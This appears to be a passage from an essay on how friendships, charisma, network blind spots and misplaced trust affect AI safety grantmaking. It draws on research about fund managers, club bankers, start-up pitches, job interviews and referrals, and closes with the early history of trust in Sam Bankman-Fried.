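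For AI safety, the closest parallel is a fund manager who works on the same research agenda as an applicant. The NIH evidence suggests that such a manager will be a little too generous, but that their opinion will still be useful. The evidence is less informative about a manager who also lives with the applicant.

### Old classmates and club lunches

Studies of finance come closer to measuring friendship, and their results depend on whose friends are involved. In *The Small World of Investing*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2008) examined data from 1990 to 2006 on 1,648 American mutual funds, which invest savers' money in shares. They checked whether each fund's manager had attended the same university as the chief executive, finance chief or chairman of the companies the fund invested in.

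The managers put more money into companies run by people from their own university, and those shares did better than their other holdings. The difference was 2.6% a year if the manager and the person running the company had only attended the same university, and 7.8% if they had studied for the same degree at the same time. Among companies with the closest ties, the ones the managers bought beat the ones they passed over by 6.8% a year.

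German bankers did much worse when dealing with acquaintances. Haselmann and colleagues obtained the 1993 to 2015 membership records of 429 branches of an elite service club, where local business leaders meet for lunch or dinner every week. A branch normally admits only one member from each industry, so a chief executive often has to wait for a place. The date he joins therefore has little to do with how his firm is doing.

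After a chief executive joined a branch, his firm's borrowing from the banker in that branch grew by about a third more than its borrowing from other banks. A bank earned 4.4 percentage points less on loans to firms in its banker's own branch than on loans to firms in other branches in the same city, and 2.7 points less than other banks earned on loans to the same firms.

The bankers charged their fellow members similar interest rates and recovered about as much when a firm defaulted. But they kept lending to failing firms after other banks had started to withdraw, and this late lending can easily wipe out the profit on a loan. In one of the paper's examples, a firm owes a bank €3 million, then €2 million, then €1 million. The bank earns 5% interest on the first two amounts, a total of €250,000. The firm defaults on the last million and the bank recovers half of it, losing €500,000.

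The bankers probably saw trouble coming. A firm's main lender usually knows it better than other banks do, and Haselmann and colleagues found that when a firm whose chief executive was not a club member defaulted, its main lender's share of its borrowing was already 17% lower than usual. By contrast, the club banker's share of a failing member's borrowing was 29% higher than usual. Bankers seem to have gained useful knowledge from doing business with a firm, but to have been slower to act on it when they knew the chief executive through the club.

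The bankers also lent more to almost every firm in the club. If they had been using inside knowledge, they would have lent more to the good firms and less to the bad ones, just as the fund managers bought shares in some classmates' companies and not in others. The firms paid the extra money out to shareholders instead of investing it, which usually meant it went to the chief executive, because most of the firms were small and family-owned.

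The fund managers' success is less encouraging for donors than it looks. Almost all of their advantage with the closest classmates came on days when there was news about the company, which suggests that they had heard the news early or found it easier to gather. Their purchases did well but their sales showed no special skill, perhaps because they heard only good news or avoided acting on bad news. Cohen and colleagues thought the results fitted less well with managers being better judges of their classmates' ability, which is the skill a donor would most want in an endorser. An applicant's friend may know that a paper is about to come out but be no better at judging whether it matters.

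The advantage also added only about 0.02% a year to the funds' overall returns, because just 0.22% of their assets were in companies with the closest ties. Investing more in those companies would have left most managers with too much money in a few companies.

### Friends who fund a project together

Funders can be close to each other as well as to applicants. Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2016), in *The cost of friendship*, studied venture capitalists, who often invest in a start-up together. Those with the same ethnic background, education or former employer were more likely to team up, an example of homophily, the tendency of people to know and prefer others like themselves. Investments they made together were less likely to succeed, and the harm was greatest in early-stage companies.

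In a 2012 version of the paper, Gompers and colleagues separated similarities that suggest ability, such as both partners having degrees from top universities, from those that suggest only affinity, such as having attended the same school. Teaming up on the basis of ability improved results, while teaming up on the basis of affinity made them worse, though not because the partners were weak. Similar partners also did not start with worse companies. They seem to have made worse decisions after investing, perhaps because they were less willing to challenge each other, although the study did not observe their conversations.

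This harm should be smaller for a donor who makes one grant and leaves the project alone than for a venture capitalist, because the donor has few later decisions to get wrong. It could be greater for funders who advise a project together or keep renewing its grant. AI safety grants also resemble early-stage investments, where the harm was greatest. Two of Timaeus's first backers were connected through the training programme MATS. The grant to Timaeus seems to have turned out well, but one grant is too little evidence to tell whether connected funders usually make good decisions.

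Venture capitalists seem to recognise some of the danger. Du and Hellman (2024), in *Getting tired of your friends*, found that investors gradually pulled back from partners they had invested with very heavily, and did so more readily when the market was booming. An investor who sticks to old partners misses the chance to work with others. AI safety funders who do the same miss that chance too, but they won't see the loss in falling profits.

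### Why the results differ

These studies cover situations that differ in who loses from a bad choice, how soon the results appear and who checks.

| People making the choice | Who bears the loss | When results appear | Who checks | Effect of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fund managers | Savers in the fund | At the next company news | Savers can compare funds' returns | Better choices |
| Indian business owners | None of the people ranking | Within months | Researchers pay some groups for honesty | Useful knowledge, less accurate when grants are at stake |
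| NIH reviewers | Taxpayers | Over years | The rest of the committee | Slightly better choices on balance |
| US venture capitalists | The investors and their backers | Over years | The fund's backers | Worse results when partners are alike |
| German bankers | The bank's owners | Over years, and later if the bank keeps lending | Head office or local politicians | Worse choices |

Five cases are too few to show which difference matters most, especially because the people also knew each other in different ways. The German study helps because it compares bankers who belonged to the same kind of club but had different amounts to lose. Young bankers at private banks, who still had promotions to win, favoured fellow members less than bankers near retirement did. Bankers also favoured fellow members less where banks faced more local competition.

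The heads of state banks, who usually keep their jobs until they retire, favoured fellow members most. After a chief executive joined the club, lending from the club's banker rose 32 percentage points more at state banks than at private ones, and the shortfall in returns on club loans was 4.4 points larger. In Büsser's interview, *Elite Networks Negatively Affect Credit Allocation in Germany*, the researchers suggest that better governance would be key to preventing such loans. State banks have aims besides profit, so low returns alone would not prove favouritism there. But their bankers also failed to distinguish good firms from bad ones in the club, which is hard to defend whatever a bank's aims are.

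AI safety donors are closer to the state banks on this point, because they do not expect their money back and so a bad grant costs them no more than a good one. A grantmaker may also keep her job whether or not the grants achieve anything. Many people in the field care about the outcome, which gives them a reason to be honest, but they can still sincerely overrate a friend. Even venture capitalists, whose own profits are at stake, do worse when they work with people like themselves.

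Slow results put AI safety donors at an even greater disadvantage. A fund manager who overrates a classmate's company sees the share price fall, and a neighbour in Amravati can see whether a business grows. The NIH can look at citations after a few years, but an AI safety donor may never learn whether a friend's project did any good.

The German loans also suggest that AI safety donors should be most careful when renewing a friend's grant after the first one has produced little. The bankers did most of the damage by continuing to lend to firms that were already in trouble. A funder can easily explain each renewal as patience, especially in a field where good research can take years. Someone with no personal tie to the grantee may be better placed to decide. The Long-Term Future Fund did turn down some applicants whose earlier grants had disappointed it, but donors cannot tell whether it was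 equally strict with its managers' friends.

Within AI safety, whether anyone checks a funding decision varies a lot. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, several managers can score an application, much as members of an NIH committee do, while Manifund mostly defers to its regrantors. A donor who gives his own money to a friend's project does not have to explain the decision to anyone.

A reviewer is also less useful if he belongs to the same circle as the people he is checking. When German voters elected a club member as mayor and he became chairman of the local state bank, the bank's lending to other members' firms rose by almost half relative to other banks. When a newly elected mayor did not become chairman, the lending did not change. State banks' returns on loans to members' firms were even lower in club branches that had a mayor among their members. Many people in AI safety who could review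 a fund's decisions are friends with the people who make them, so a second person's approval may add less protection than it seems to.

The NIH results suggest, though, that keeping everyone who knows the applicant out of the process would be a mistake. When Evan Hubinger's mentee applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, the fund could use what Hubinger knew without giving him a vote. He might still have thought too highly of his mentee, so the other managers had to decide how far to trust his opinion.

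## Charisma and the judgement of people in interviews

An applicant with no friends at a fund can still win over its staff in one phone call. When Zvi Mowshowitz was a recommender, his calls with applicants usually took no more than an hour, and he rarely spent more than another hour on each applicant off the phone. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for whatever might lead him to reject a proposal fastest, which leaves more time for the strongest ones. An applicant who comes across badly in the first few minutes may not get a chance to recover.

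The 80,000 Hours guide says that judging people includes asking whether a team is capable, well run and, for some kinds of work, "charismatic and likeable". Its author, who used to work for 80,000 Hours' main funder, Coefficient Giving, has often heard grantmakers say that someone would not come across well on Capitol Hill.

Grantmakers also have to persuade the funders who approve their grants. According to 80,000 Hours, these funders usually know less about the field than the grantmakers and care more about whether a grant excites them personally. *SFF is very suboptimal*, an essay by a recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, describes recommenders competing to convince the funders to back their choices. A project can therefore benefit from both the applicant's charm and the grantmaker's.

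### Enthusiasm in start-up pitches

Nobody has measured how much charm helps people who apply for AI safety grants, but there is good evidence from start-ups. Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, found that start-ups with warm, passionate pitches were more likely to get funding, but that among funded start-ups, those with the warmest pitches did worse.

Hu and Ma collected 1,139 videos that founders had made for their applications to five American accelerators, which invest a fixed sum in young companies. A typical video lasted just over a minute. Software scored the founders' facial expressions ten times a second, rated how excited and how pleasant their voices sounded, and counted positive, negative and friendly words. Hu and Ma combined these scores into a single measure of positivity. This measure depends mostly on the voice, with a correlation of about 0.9 with vocal excitement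 and less than 0.1 with smiling. When people compared pairs of videos, they agreed with the software about which was more positive almost 90% of the time.

The accelerators funded 8.5% of the start-ups. A pitch one standard deviation more positive than average, which is more positive than about five in six pitches, was 3 percentage points more likely to be funded. They funded 12% of the most positive fifth of pitches and 6% of the least positive fifth. Smiling had an effect of its own. Hu told UBC Sauder, the business school where he works, that smiling for ten seconds longer in a one-minute video raises the chance of investment by about 15%, which would take it from 8.5% to just under 10%. Founders who talked more about ability and competitiveness did worse.

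The effect does not seem to be due to positive founders having better companies. It hardly changed when Hu and Ma took account of founders' education and work experience, and among start-ups that had received early funding, those with more positive pitches later did worse. Start-ups with pitches one standard deviation more positive had roughly 15% fewer employees by July 2019. They were also 9 percentage points less likely to have raised more venture capital and 4 percentage points less likely to have a working website.

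Hu and Ma think investors set a lower bar for enthusiastic founders, not that enthusiasm is bad for a company. Suppose lively and flat founders run equally good companies, and investors fund 12 of 100 lively founders and 6 of 100 flat ones. The six flat founders had to be outstanding on paper, and four of them succeed. The 12 lively founders include six who are equally outstanding, four of whom succeed, and six weaker ones, two of whom succeed. The success rate is then 67% for the funded flat founders and 50% for the funded lively ones, even though the two groups of 100 were equally good.

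For AI safety donors, the main gap in this evidence is that few of the companies were old enough to have become big successes. A funder who expects a few grants to produce most of the benefit would want to know whether enthusiastic founders are more likely to lead those few projects. Hu and Ma looked at the top tenth of companies by funding and staff, and found either the same negative pattern or no clear pattern.

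Hu and Ma also tested why enthusiastic pitches persuade. They showed ten pitch videos each to 102 business students at Yale, who chose which start-ups to back and earned course points if those companies did well. The students preferred the more positive pitches, partly because they thought those companies were more likely to survive. Hu and Ma attribute 82% of the effect on the students' choices to mistaken beliefs and 18% to liking enthusiastic founders.

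The 82% share attributed to mistaken beliefs is probably too high. One standard deviation of positivity raised the students' estimates of survival by only 2 points. Most of the error that Hu and Ma count is a 12-point fall in actual survival among funded companies, which the students could hardly have predicted without knowing that investors favour lively founders. If positivity had made no difference to survival, the same calculation would put the share at about 40%. Even that would matter to a grantmaker, because she may try to ignore how much she likes an applicant and still be misled if the applicant's charm has made the project seem more promising.

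Enthusiasm affected funding at least four times as much for all-women teams as for all-male teams, although the difference was only marginally significant in a direct comparison. If grantmakers react the same way, sounding unenthusiastic on a phone call hurts a reserved woman's chances of funding more than a reserved man's.

### What interviews add

A phone call, unlike a video, lets the grantmaker ask questions, but people tend to overestimate how much they learn from the answers. In 1979 the Texas legislature made a medical school in Houston admit 50 more students, whom it had already rejected largely because of their interviews. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, recount that by the end of their training and a year of practice, these students had done as well as the students the school had first accepted.

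In an unstructured interview, interviewers ask whatever they like, as most people do on a call with an applicant. Dana and colleagues tested whether such interviews help by having 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grades for one term. The interviewers were also given the student's previous grades and told that these were the best available statistical predictor. Most of them then predicted the grades of a second student they had not met.

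The correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.31 with an interview and 0.61 without one. Using previous grades alone would have given a correlation of 0.65. Dana and colleagues think the interviews distracted people from the one fact that was really informative.

In one version of the experiment, the interviewees secretly gave random answers in the second half of the interview. The interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. The interviewee said yes if the last two words of the question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. None of the interviews broke down. These interviewers were as likely as the others to say they had learned a lot about the person and received valuable information, and their predictions were no less accurate.

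People seem able to fit almost any answer into a coherent story. Dana and colleagues describe a job candidate who arrived 25 minutes late and impressed the panel by staying calm. She had been told the wrong time and believed she was early. The panel never asked about it, and could just as easily have decided she was arrogant.

It is less certain that interviews make predictions less accurate than that they create false confidence. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them, and their predictions were about equally poor with an interview (0.28) and without one (0.26). But 19 of the 32 who had watched random answers thought the answers were real, even after hearing that half the interviews were random. In a third study, 57% of students said they would rather have a random interview than none when predicting grades.

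*Overconfidence in personnel selection* (Kausel Vecchiola, Culbertson and Madrid, 2016) found that even professionals responsible for hiring were more overconfident when they had information from an unstructured interview as well as test scores.

AI safety grantmakers seldom have anything as informative as a student's previous grades, so a call is less likely to distract them from better evidence, and they may learn more from it. The risk of distraction is greatest when an applicant has already published research or run a project, because a pleasant conversation can lead grantmakers to overlook that record.

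Interviewers can do better with a structured interview, in which they ask every applicant the same questions about the work and score the answers in the same way. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-estimated how well various hiring methods predict performance at work, and concluded that earlier researchers had overstated how well most of them do so. Their 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, lists the new estimates as correlations. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that the better-scoring of two random applicants will also be the better worker, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

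| Method | Correlation with job performance | Chance of picking the better of two applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 63% |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Coin toss | 0 | 50% |

These figures are averages, and results vary widely between workplaces. In roughly the worst tenth of settings, an unstructured interview would do no better than chance, and a structured interview would do at best about as well as an average unstructured one. Much of this research also measures performance by supervisors' ratings. Supervisors can be charmed too, so interviews may look more useful than they are.

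Sackett and colleagues point out that their top-ranked methods are mostly specific to the job and do better than measures of general ability or personality. A grantmaker who asks each applicant how they dealt with a failed experiment will probably learn more than one who chats and forms an impression. A grantmaker could also have someone competent read the applicant's last paper.

### When charisma is part of the job

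Grantmakers can reply that some grantees need to be persuasive. Coefficient Giving tells would-be founders that they will have to present a compelling theory of change, which explains how their work would lead to the result they want. A founder may also have to recruit researchers who could earn far more at an AI company. An advocate who annoys legislators will achieve little, even with a good policy.

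One way to judge whether charm is a real qualification is to ask whether the applicant would still need it to do the project once it was funded. An advocate would, and so would someone who runs a training programme and has to attract students. A mathematician who works alone on AI alignment theory mostly would not. The director of a research group, who has to hire and keep staff, is somewhere in between.

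Even where charm is useful, evaluators can give it too much weight. Start-up founders have to win over customers, staff and investors, yet the most positive founders in Hu and Ma's study were less likely to raise more venture capital. Chief executives also need social skill. Research by Kaplan and Sorensen, cited by Hu and Ma, found that boards were more likely to hire candidates with strong interpersonal skills, but in companies backed by venture capital, those skills were associated with worse performance afterwards. A board that overvalues charm will accept charming candidates who are weaker in other ways.

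A call with a grantmaker is also a poor test of whether an applicant can charm people on Capitol Hill. The grantmaker already worries about AI and knows the field's vocabulary, while a congressional aide may have 15 minutes and no interest in the subject. A donor would learn more by asking aides who have met the applicant whether they would take another meeting. The donor still has to judge the policy, because a persuasive advocate can do more damage if the policy is bad.

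Fundraising is the hardest case, because a project that cannot raise money will close, so a donor who wants it to last has some reason to value a founder who is good at asking. But if that founder raises $500,000 from AI safety funders who would otherwise have spent it on equally good projects, the field as a whole gains nothing. If the money comes from a foundation that would otherwise have given nothing to AI safety, the field gains all of it. Most of the field's money comes from a few funders, so much of what a charming founder raises would probably otherwise have gone to other applicants.

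### Why several people fall for the same applicant

A second vouch adds little if the second endorser copied the first. It can also add little if the two endorsers have never spoken to each other but the applicant charmed them both. Sam Bankman-Fried, for example, impressed many people in effective altruism before his fraud came to light.

Suppose again that one project in ten is good, and that each endorser vouches for 60% of good projects and 10% of bad ones. This time, endorsers are more often fooled by charming applicants, who run a tenth of the bad projects. Each endorser vouches for 55% of those and only 5% of the other bad ones, so the overall rate for bad projects is still 10%. Charm doesn't affect how they judge good projects.

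One vouch raises the chance that a project is good to 40%, as before. A second raises it to 55%, and a third to 59%. If the endorsers' mistakes were unrelated, the second would raise it to 80% and the third to 96%. The third vouch adds so little because more than nine in ten of the bad projects with two vouches have a charming applicant, who has a good chance of winning over the third endorser too.

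If the third endorser is just as accurate but has only read the applicant's work, and so is unaffected by charm, the chance rises to 88%. A donor with two enthusiastic opinions from people who met the applicant should therefore look for a third from someone who has not. Counting endorsements is particularly misleading with sociable applicants, who may have more endorsements because they have met more people.

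## Projects that nobody in the network knows

Some applicants have no endorsements because nobody at the funds or among the funders' friends has met them. After his first round as a recommender, in 2021, Zvi Mowshowitz described how such outsiders lose out. Many never hear that the money exists, or don't know what a successful application looks like. If they do apply, recommenders have no quick way to find out about them, whereas they can form a view of an insider in minutes if they know that person or someone who does. Mowshowitz also noticed that his colleagues were more relaxed about organisations with a credible link to effective altruism, which they trusted not to do anything alarming.

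Most of the $9.6 million in that round went to organisations whose applications carried the movement's branding, although the fund has no formal tie to the movement. Nobody published what share of all applicants had such branding, so the recommenders may simply have funded the people who applied. Insiders can also be too close to an applicant to help decide on its funding. Mowshowitz had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone, and he believes this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

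More advertising would help people who haven't heard of the funding, but it would not make them easier to evaluate or lead evaluators to trust them.

### Two pools of projects

Suppose the donors in a network know of 200 projects, 40 of them strong. Checking one takes an hour, most of it spent talking to a mutual acquaintance. There are another 2,000 projects that nobody in the network knows, 60 of them strong. Checking one of these takes five hours, because the donor has to read the work and find someone qualified to judge it.

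A donor can expect to find 40 ÷ 200 = 0.2 strong projects per hour spent on the known projects, and 60 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 5 = 0.006 per hour spent on the unknown ones. In 50 hours, he can expect to find ten strong projects among those the network knows, but he has only about a one-in-four chance of finding any among the others. He is right to stay with the known projects, although this means ignoring 60 of the 100 strong projects.

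The field finds fewer strong projects when every donor reasons this way. Suppose there are ten donors with 200 hours each. If each of them checks all the known projects, they spend 2,000 hours finding the same 40 strong ones. If one donor did this and shared the results, the other nine could use their 1,800 hours to check 360 unknown projects and would find about 11 more strong ones, for a total of 51. A donor who cares about the total should switch to unknown projects even if nobody else does, provided he is sure the others will fund all 40. But he can't be sure, because funders keep most of their notes private.

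The more money the donors have, the more this matters. If the ten donors can afford only 30 grants between them, they can spend everything on strong projects they already know. If they can afford 100, more than half the money will go to weaker projects or go unspent.

Mowshowitz saw money to spare in 2021 and too little by 2024. Lightspeed Grants also had more good applications than money in an open round that drew about 600 requests. One evaluator found $15 million to $20 million worth of grants that met his usual standard, but expected the round to pay out $5 million to $10 million. He guessed that with more time he could have found another $5 million to $10 million worth.

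While money is that short, donors have little reason to look harder for projects run by strangers. But if even a few per cent of the new AI fortunes reaches the field, donors could run out of strong projects they know. In the example, finding a strong unknown project takes about 167 hours, or roughly $17,000 at $100 an hour. That is a lot to add to a $20,000 grant but might be reasonable for a $200,000 one.

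### What the field knows about who gets funded

In 2022 an employee of BERI, a nonprofit that supports research on existential risk, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that effective altruism relied too heavily on personal connections. Several large funders, including Open Philanthropy and Longview, did not take general applications, and Open Philanthropy expected to find most of its grants by searching and networking. The author asked how many physicists live in a group house with the person who evaluates their grants, and warned that friends are slow to criticise one another and that a system built on acquaintance would not cope with growth. But the author had no figures for other fields, and was least confident that effective altruism relies on connections more than other fields do.

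According to a late-2026 overview by Manifund, anyone can now apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons or Manifund itself. Coefficient takes applications only through calls for proposals, and Longview, the Astralis Foundation and OpenAI's foundation still take no general applications.

The most detailed figures on where grants go are from 2019 and concern community building, not AI safety research. An anonymous critic, who hinted at having been turned down for some of the money, sorted the grants of three programmes by location. About 85% of the money had gone to European projects, and just over half to people or projects with close ties to Oxford, Cambridge or London. One programme paid people to run local groups, and about 90% of the staff it funded were at European groups, although only about half of all groups were in Europe. The critic used broad categories, counting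 a grant for an Oxford graduate to study at Harvard as Oxford money.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran that programme, replied that it had accepted 80% of applications from the UK, 60% from the rest of Europe, 50% from the San Francisco Bay Area, 80% from elsewhere in the United States and 65% to 70% from other countries. So the programme does not seem to have favoured European applicants, but more Europeans applied, and they tended to ask for more money. Poor publicity may be part of the reason. One well-connected member mentioned the first round to about three people in the Bay Area, and none had heard of it. The second round was open for less than three weeks.

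The Centre also disclosed that the head of the programme had already spoken to about half the applicants. He accepted 70% of the applicants he had spoken to and 50% of the rest. He may have trusted people more once he had met them, or the conversations may have helped unsuitable people decide not to apply. The Centre did not say how many applicants there were, so the gap could also be due to chance. It conceded that EA Grants, another of its programmes, had relied too much on its grantmakers' contacts in rounds that were closed to the public. One such round paid out about $850,000 in 22 grants. The open round before it attracted 722 applications and paid out $480,000.

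Clark's *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (April 2026) describes applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for the first time, without contacts, from a small town in Michigan. She was building a local server for AI that people could reliably shut down, and had learned of the fund from a newsletter. She set up a company to apply, but an online bank refused it an account, probably because it was only days old. She also filled in a long form meant for charities before discovering that companies had their own. None of these problems were related to the quality of her project. She got help when one of the fund's recommenders publicly offered to read people's descriptions. He told her that hers was too abstract, and she rewrote it before the deadline.

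Clark concludes that the real filter is whether people know about the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because, she says, it approves over 95% of those who ask for a speculation grant. She has misread the fund's figure, which leaves out applications that nobody evaluated. If 1,000 people applied, speculators backed 100 of them and recommenders added four others, the fund could report 96% (100 of 104) even though speculators had turned down nine applicants in ten.

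The fund does not publish the real acceptance rate, but Mowshowitz, who is also a speculator, calls this stage a strong quality filter. An outsider who has heard of the fund must still persuade a speculator, usually a stranger. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) names 18 of the fund's roughly 40 speculators and gives email addresses for six. An insider may already know several of the others.

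This is weak evidence for a claim about the whole field. The 2019 figures are old and come from a neighbouring field, and Clark had heard of the fund, so we can learn little from her experience about people who haven't. A public database now covers more than 4,500 AI safety grants, which would allow a much better count by place and institution. But it records only money that projects received, not applications that funders turned down.

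### How referrals left out women in Malawi

A field experiment in Malawi gives much firmer evidence of how a network passes over people. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2016), in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, worked with a research organisation that was hiring people to conduct surveys. The organisation put up posters in two cities in 2011, and 816 people, 38% of them women, came to a half-day session of tests. Before leaving, each applicant was offered a fee of several dollars to refer a friend or relative for the same job.

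The researchers randomly assigned applicants to refer a man, a woman, or a person of either gender. The table compares the original applicants with the people referred by those who could choose either.

| How candidates came | Women | Passed the tests | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posters | 38% | 53% | 19% |
| Referred by men | 23% | 53% | 11% |
| Referred by women | 43% | 43% | 18% |

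When referrers had a free choice, 30% of all the people they referred were women. Relying on women's referrals would not have solved the organisation's problem, because the people women referred seemed less likely to pass, though that difference could be chance.

Homophily can mean that people mostly know others like themselves or that they prefer them. Of the men told to refer a woman, 84% did so, the same share as among men told to refer a man. Overall, the women they referred were about as likely to pass as the men who were referred. This suggests that the men could reach qualified women but usually chose not to, or didn't think of them. Beaman and colleagues suggest that an applicant may mention the job to the next person he meets, who is more likely to be a man. They also cite a study of a call centre where men were the disadvantaged group and were less likely to receive referrals, so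 the pattern need not come from a low opinion of women.

Offering some applicants a larger fee if the person they referred passed did not correct the imbalance. Men who could refer anyone chose women 21% of the time with this bonus and 23% of the time with a fixed fee. The bonus did help when men had to refer a man, and 62% of those candidates passed, compared with 41% when men had to refer a woman. The men may have been worse at telling which of the women they knew would do well, or good female candidates may have been harder to persuade.

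If the organisation had stopped putting up posters and hired only through referrals, the share of women would have fallen from 38% to 31% in the first round and then settled at about 29%. This assumes that each group of recruits would have referred the next at the same rates.

In AI safety, the similarity might be a shared university, city or training programme. An endorser asked "Do you know anyone good?" will probably think of people she sees every week. If a donor asks her for a good researcher outside London and the Bay Area, she may well know one. This question is easy to ask, but the Malawi results suggest that she may be a worse judge of people less like herself.

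The experiment is a limited guide. The people making referrals were job applicants, who might have held back strong candidates to avoid competing with them. The researchers told some applicants that only the top half would pass and found no sign that this made their referrals worse, but the estimates are imprecise. Also, almost every man knows some women, but possibly nobody in an AI safety donor's network knows anyone in Clark's town. Asking endorsers to think harder can bring in people at the edge of a network, but not people whom nobody in it knows.

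### Open calls and active searching

An open call, in which anyone may apply, is the obvious way to reach these projects. In 2026, for example, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, computing power and office space in San Francisco and Berlin, with a new site in Cape Town. Open calls can lead to many grants. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund's mostly part-time staff evaluated over 1,000 applications and recommended more than 300 grants worth about $13 million. It is unclear how many of those grants went to strangers.

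Funders can spend less time on an open call by reading every application quickly before checking any closely. Suppose a 15-minute read of each of the 2,000 unknown projects lets through 70% of the strong ones and 10% of the rest. That takes 500 hours and leaves 236 projects, 42 of them strong. Checking those at five hours each takes another 1,180 hours. The funder then finds a strong project every 40 hours instead of every 167, though that is still eight times as long as among projects the network knows. The 18 strong projects rejected would probably include some with badly written applications, and Clark's might have been one of them without the recommender's advice.

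Even a willing funder can get stuck at the second stage. *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), a report on an open grants programme run through a blog, says some applicants missed out because the organiser couldn't find the right person to confirm they were legitimate. He also had to pass on several AI alignment proposals without fully evaluating them. Mowshowitz apologised to outsiders whose projects he might have supported if he'd had time to investigate, and urged outsiders to keep applying because the likely reward still far outweighed the effort.

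Funders can also look for projects themselves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets its recommenders invite organisations to apply, as Mowshowitz did in 2021, and it created its 2026 theme rounds partly for projects that earlier rounds might not have supported. But a recommender who invites people he has heard of is still using his own network. The 2022 post suggested holding events jointly with other fields, such as public health, and advertising grants outside effective altruism, which would introduce grantmakers to people their friends don't know.

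Some people in the field think that being unknown is usually evidence against an outsider. In the 2019 discussion, one participant pointed out that venture capital is also concentrated in a few places, although investors have a strong incentive to look elsewhere. He thought good founders manage to meet investors, and that one who can't get a meeting may be in the wrong line of work. He argued that community organisers should likewise be able to meet grantmakers. Another participant answered that a local community, unlike a company, can't move to a technology hub.

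The argument is stronger for organisers, whose job is to get to know people, than for a mathematician who works alone. Unknown applicants are probably weaker on average, as assumed in the example of the two pools, where 3% of unknown projects are strong compared with 20% of known ones. That is a good reason to spend less time on each unknown project, but it doesn't justify ignoring them all. The harm from ignoring them depends on how people become known. If good work gets noticed within a year or two, the network's neglect mainly delays strong newcomers, but if people become known mainly by living in Berkeley, the field may never find some of its best researchers.

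Donors can also keep a project unfunded by treating its lack of funding as a bad sign. One person involved in setting up a network of AI safety donors had heard that funders ask new projects without contacts why nobody else has funded them, and that some projects never start as a result. The question is a sensible guard against adverse selection, because other funders may have already turned the project down. But if no funder has examined it, each donor who treats its lack of money as a rejection makes the next one more suspicious.

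### What records of rejected applicants could settle

A fund could keep better records to find out whether it is too hard on strangers. For each application, it would note how the applicant heard of the fund, whether anyone on the staff knew them, the score and the decision. A few years later, it would look up what the applicants had done, including those it rejected.

A fund can test whether it sets strangers a higher bar by comparing the strangers and acquaintances who only just got funded. If the strangers go on to do better work, their bar was higher. Comparing acceptance rates would not be enough, because acquaintances may have better projects. The fund could also look at how rejected applicants did if they found money elsewhere. To learn about those who didn't, it would have to choose some borderline projects by lottery and compare the winners with the losers.

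Even complete records would miss people who never applied. A survey could reach some of them, for example by asking everyone who has published on AI safety at a major conference which funders they have heard of and whether they have ever applied.

Little of this information is available now. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) gives no feedback to applicants it does not recommend, and generally does not track what grantees do afterwards. In *What countries are worth funding*, an applicant from Romania rejected by a community-building fund asks how much money goes to each country and how many applications there are. The applicant accepts that the rejection may have had nothing to do with Romania, but could not find out. The Mozilla Foundation, which also turned Clark down, told her that over 1,000 people from 114 countries had applied for ten places, and described what the strongest applications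 had in common. She used this advice to improve her application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

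## When a trusted person deceives or changes course

Donors who back people they know may miss good people they don't know, but they expect fewer unpleasant surprises. The worst surprise in AI safety funding so far came from an insider, Sam Bankman-Fried. He was a donor rather than a grantee, so the people who relied on vouches for him were mostly those who lent him money, worked for him or accepted his grants.

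### How trust in Bankman-Fried spread

Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, was the first person in the movement to meet Bankman-Fried face to face. In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal* (2024), a podcast interview, MacAskill recalls having lunch with him in 2012, before a talk on choosing a career to do good. One idea they discussed was taking a highly paid job to give the money away. Six months later Bankman-Fried had an internship at the trading firm Jane Street, and MacAskill believed that he later gave away perhaps half of what he earned there. These choices were good evidence that Bankman-Fried acted on his moral beliefs, but not evidence of how he would treat colleagues or look after other people's money.

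In autumn 2017 Bankman-Fried founded a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, they planned to donate half the profits, and almost all the early staff came from the effective altruism movement. The firm had no track record, but people in the movement knew both founders and provided its first money. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million. TIME's sources thought that raising this much elsewhere would have taken months and come with worse terms.

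In April 2018 four Alameda executives asked Bankman-Fried to resign. In a document they had prepared, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results, and said he would lie for his own gain. He refused, and the managers left instead, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. Naia Bouscal, a former engineer there, told TIME that the firm had not known how much money it had.

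Around the same time, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, about Bankman-Fried's honesty, his relationships with subordinates, and his registering himself as the firm's sole owner after promising to share ownership. Nobody reported a crime, and prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019, after these people had left. But by the end of 2018, senior figures were debating whether he should stay on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, as Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported soon after the collapse. He left the board in 2019.

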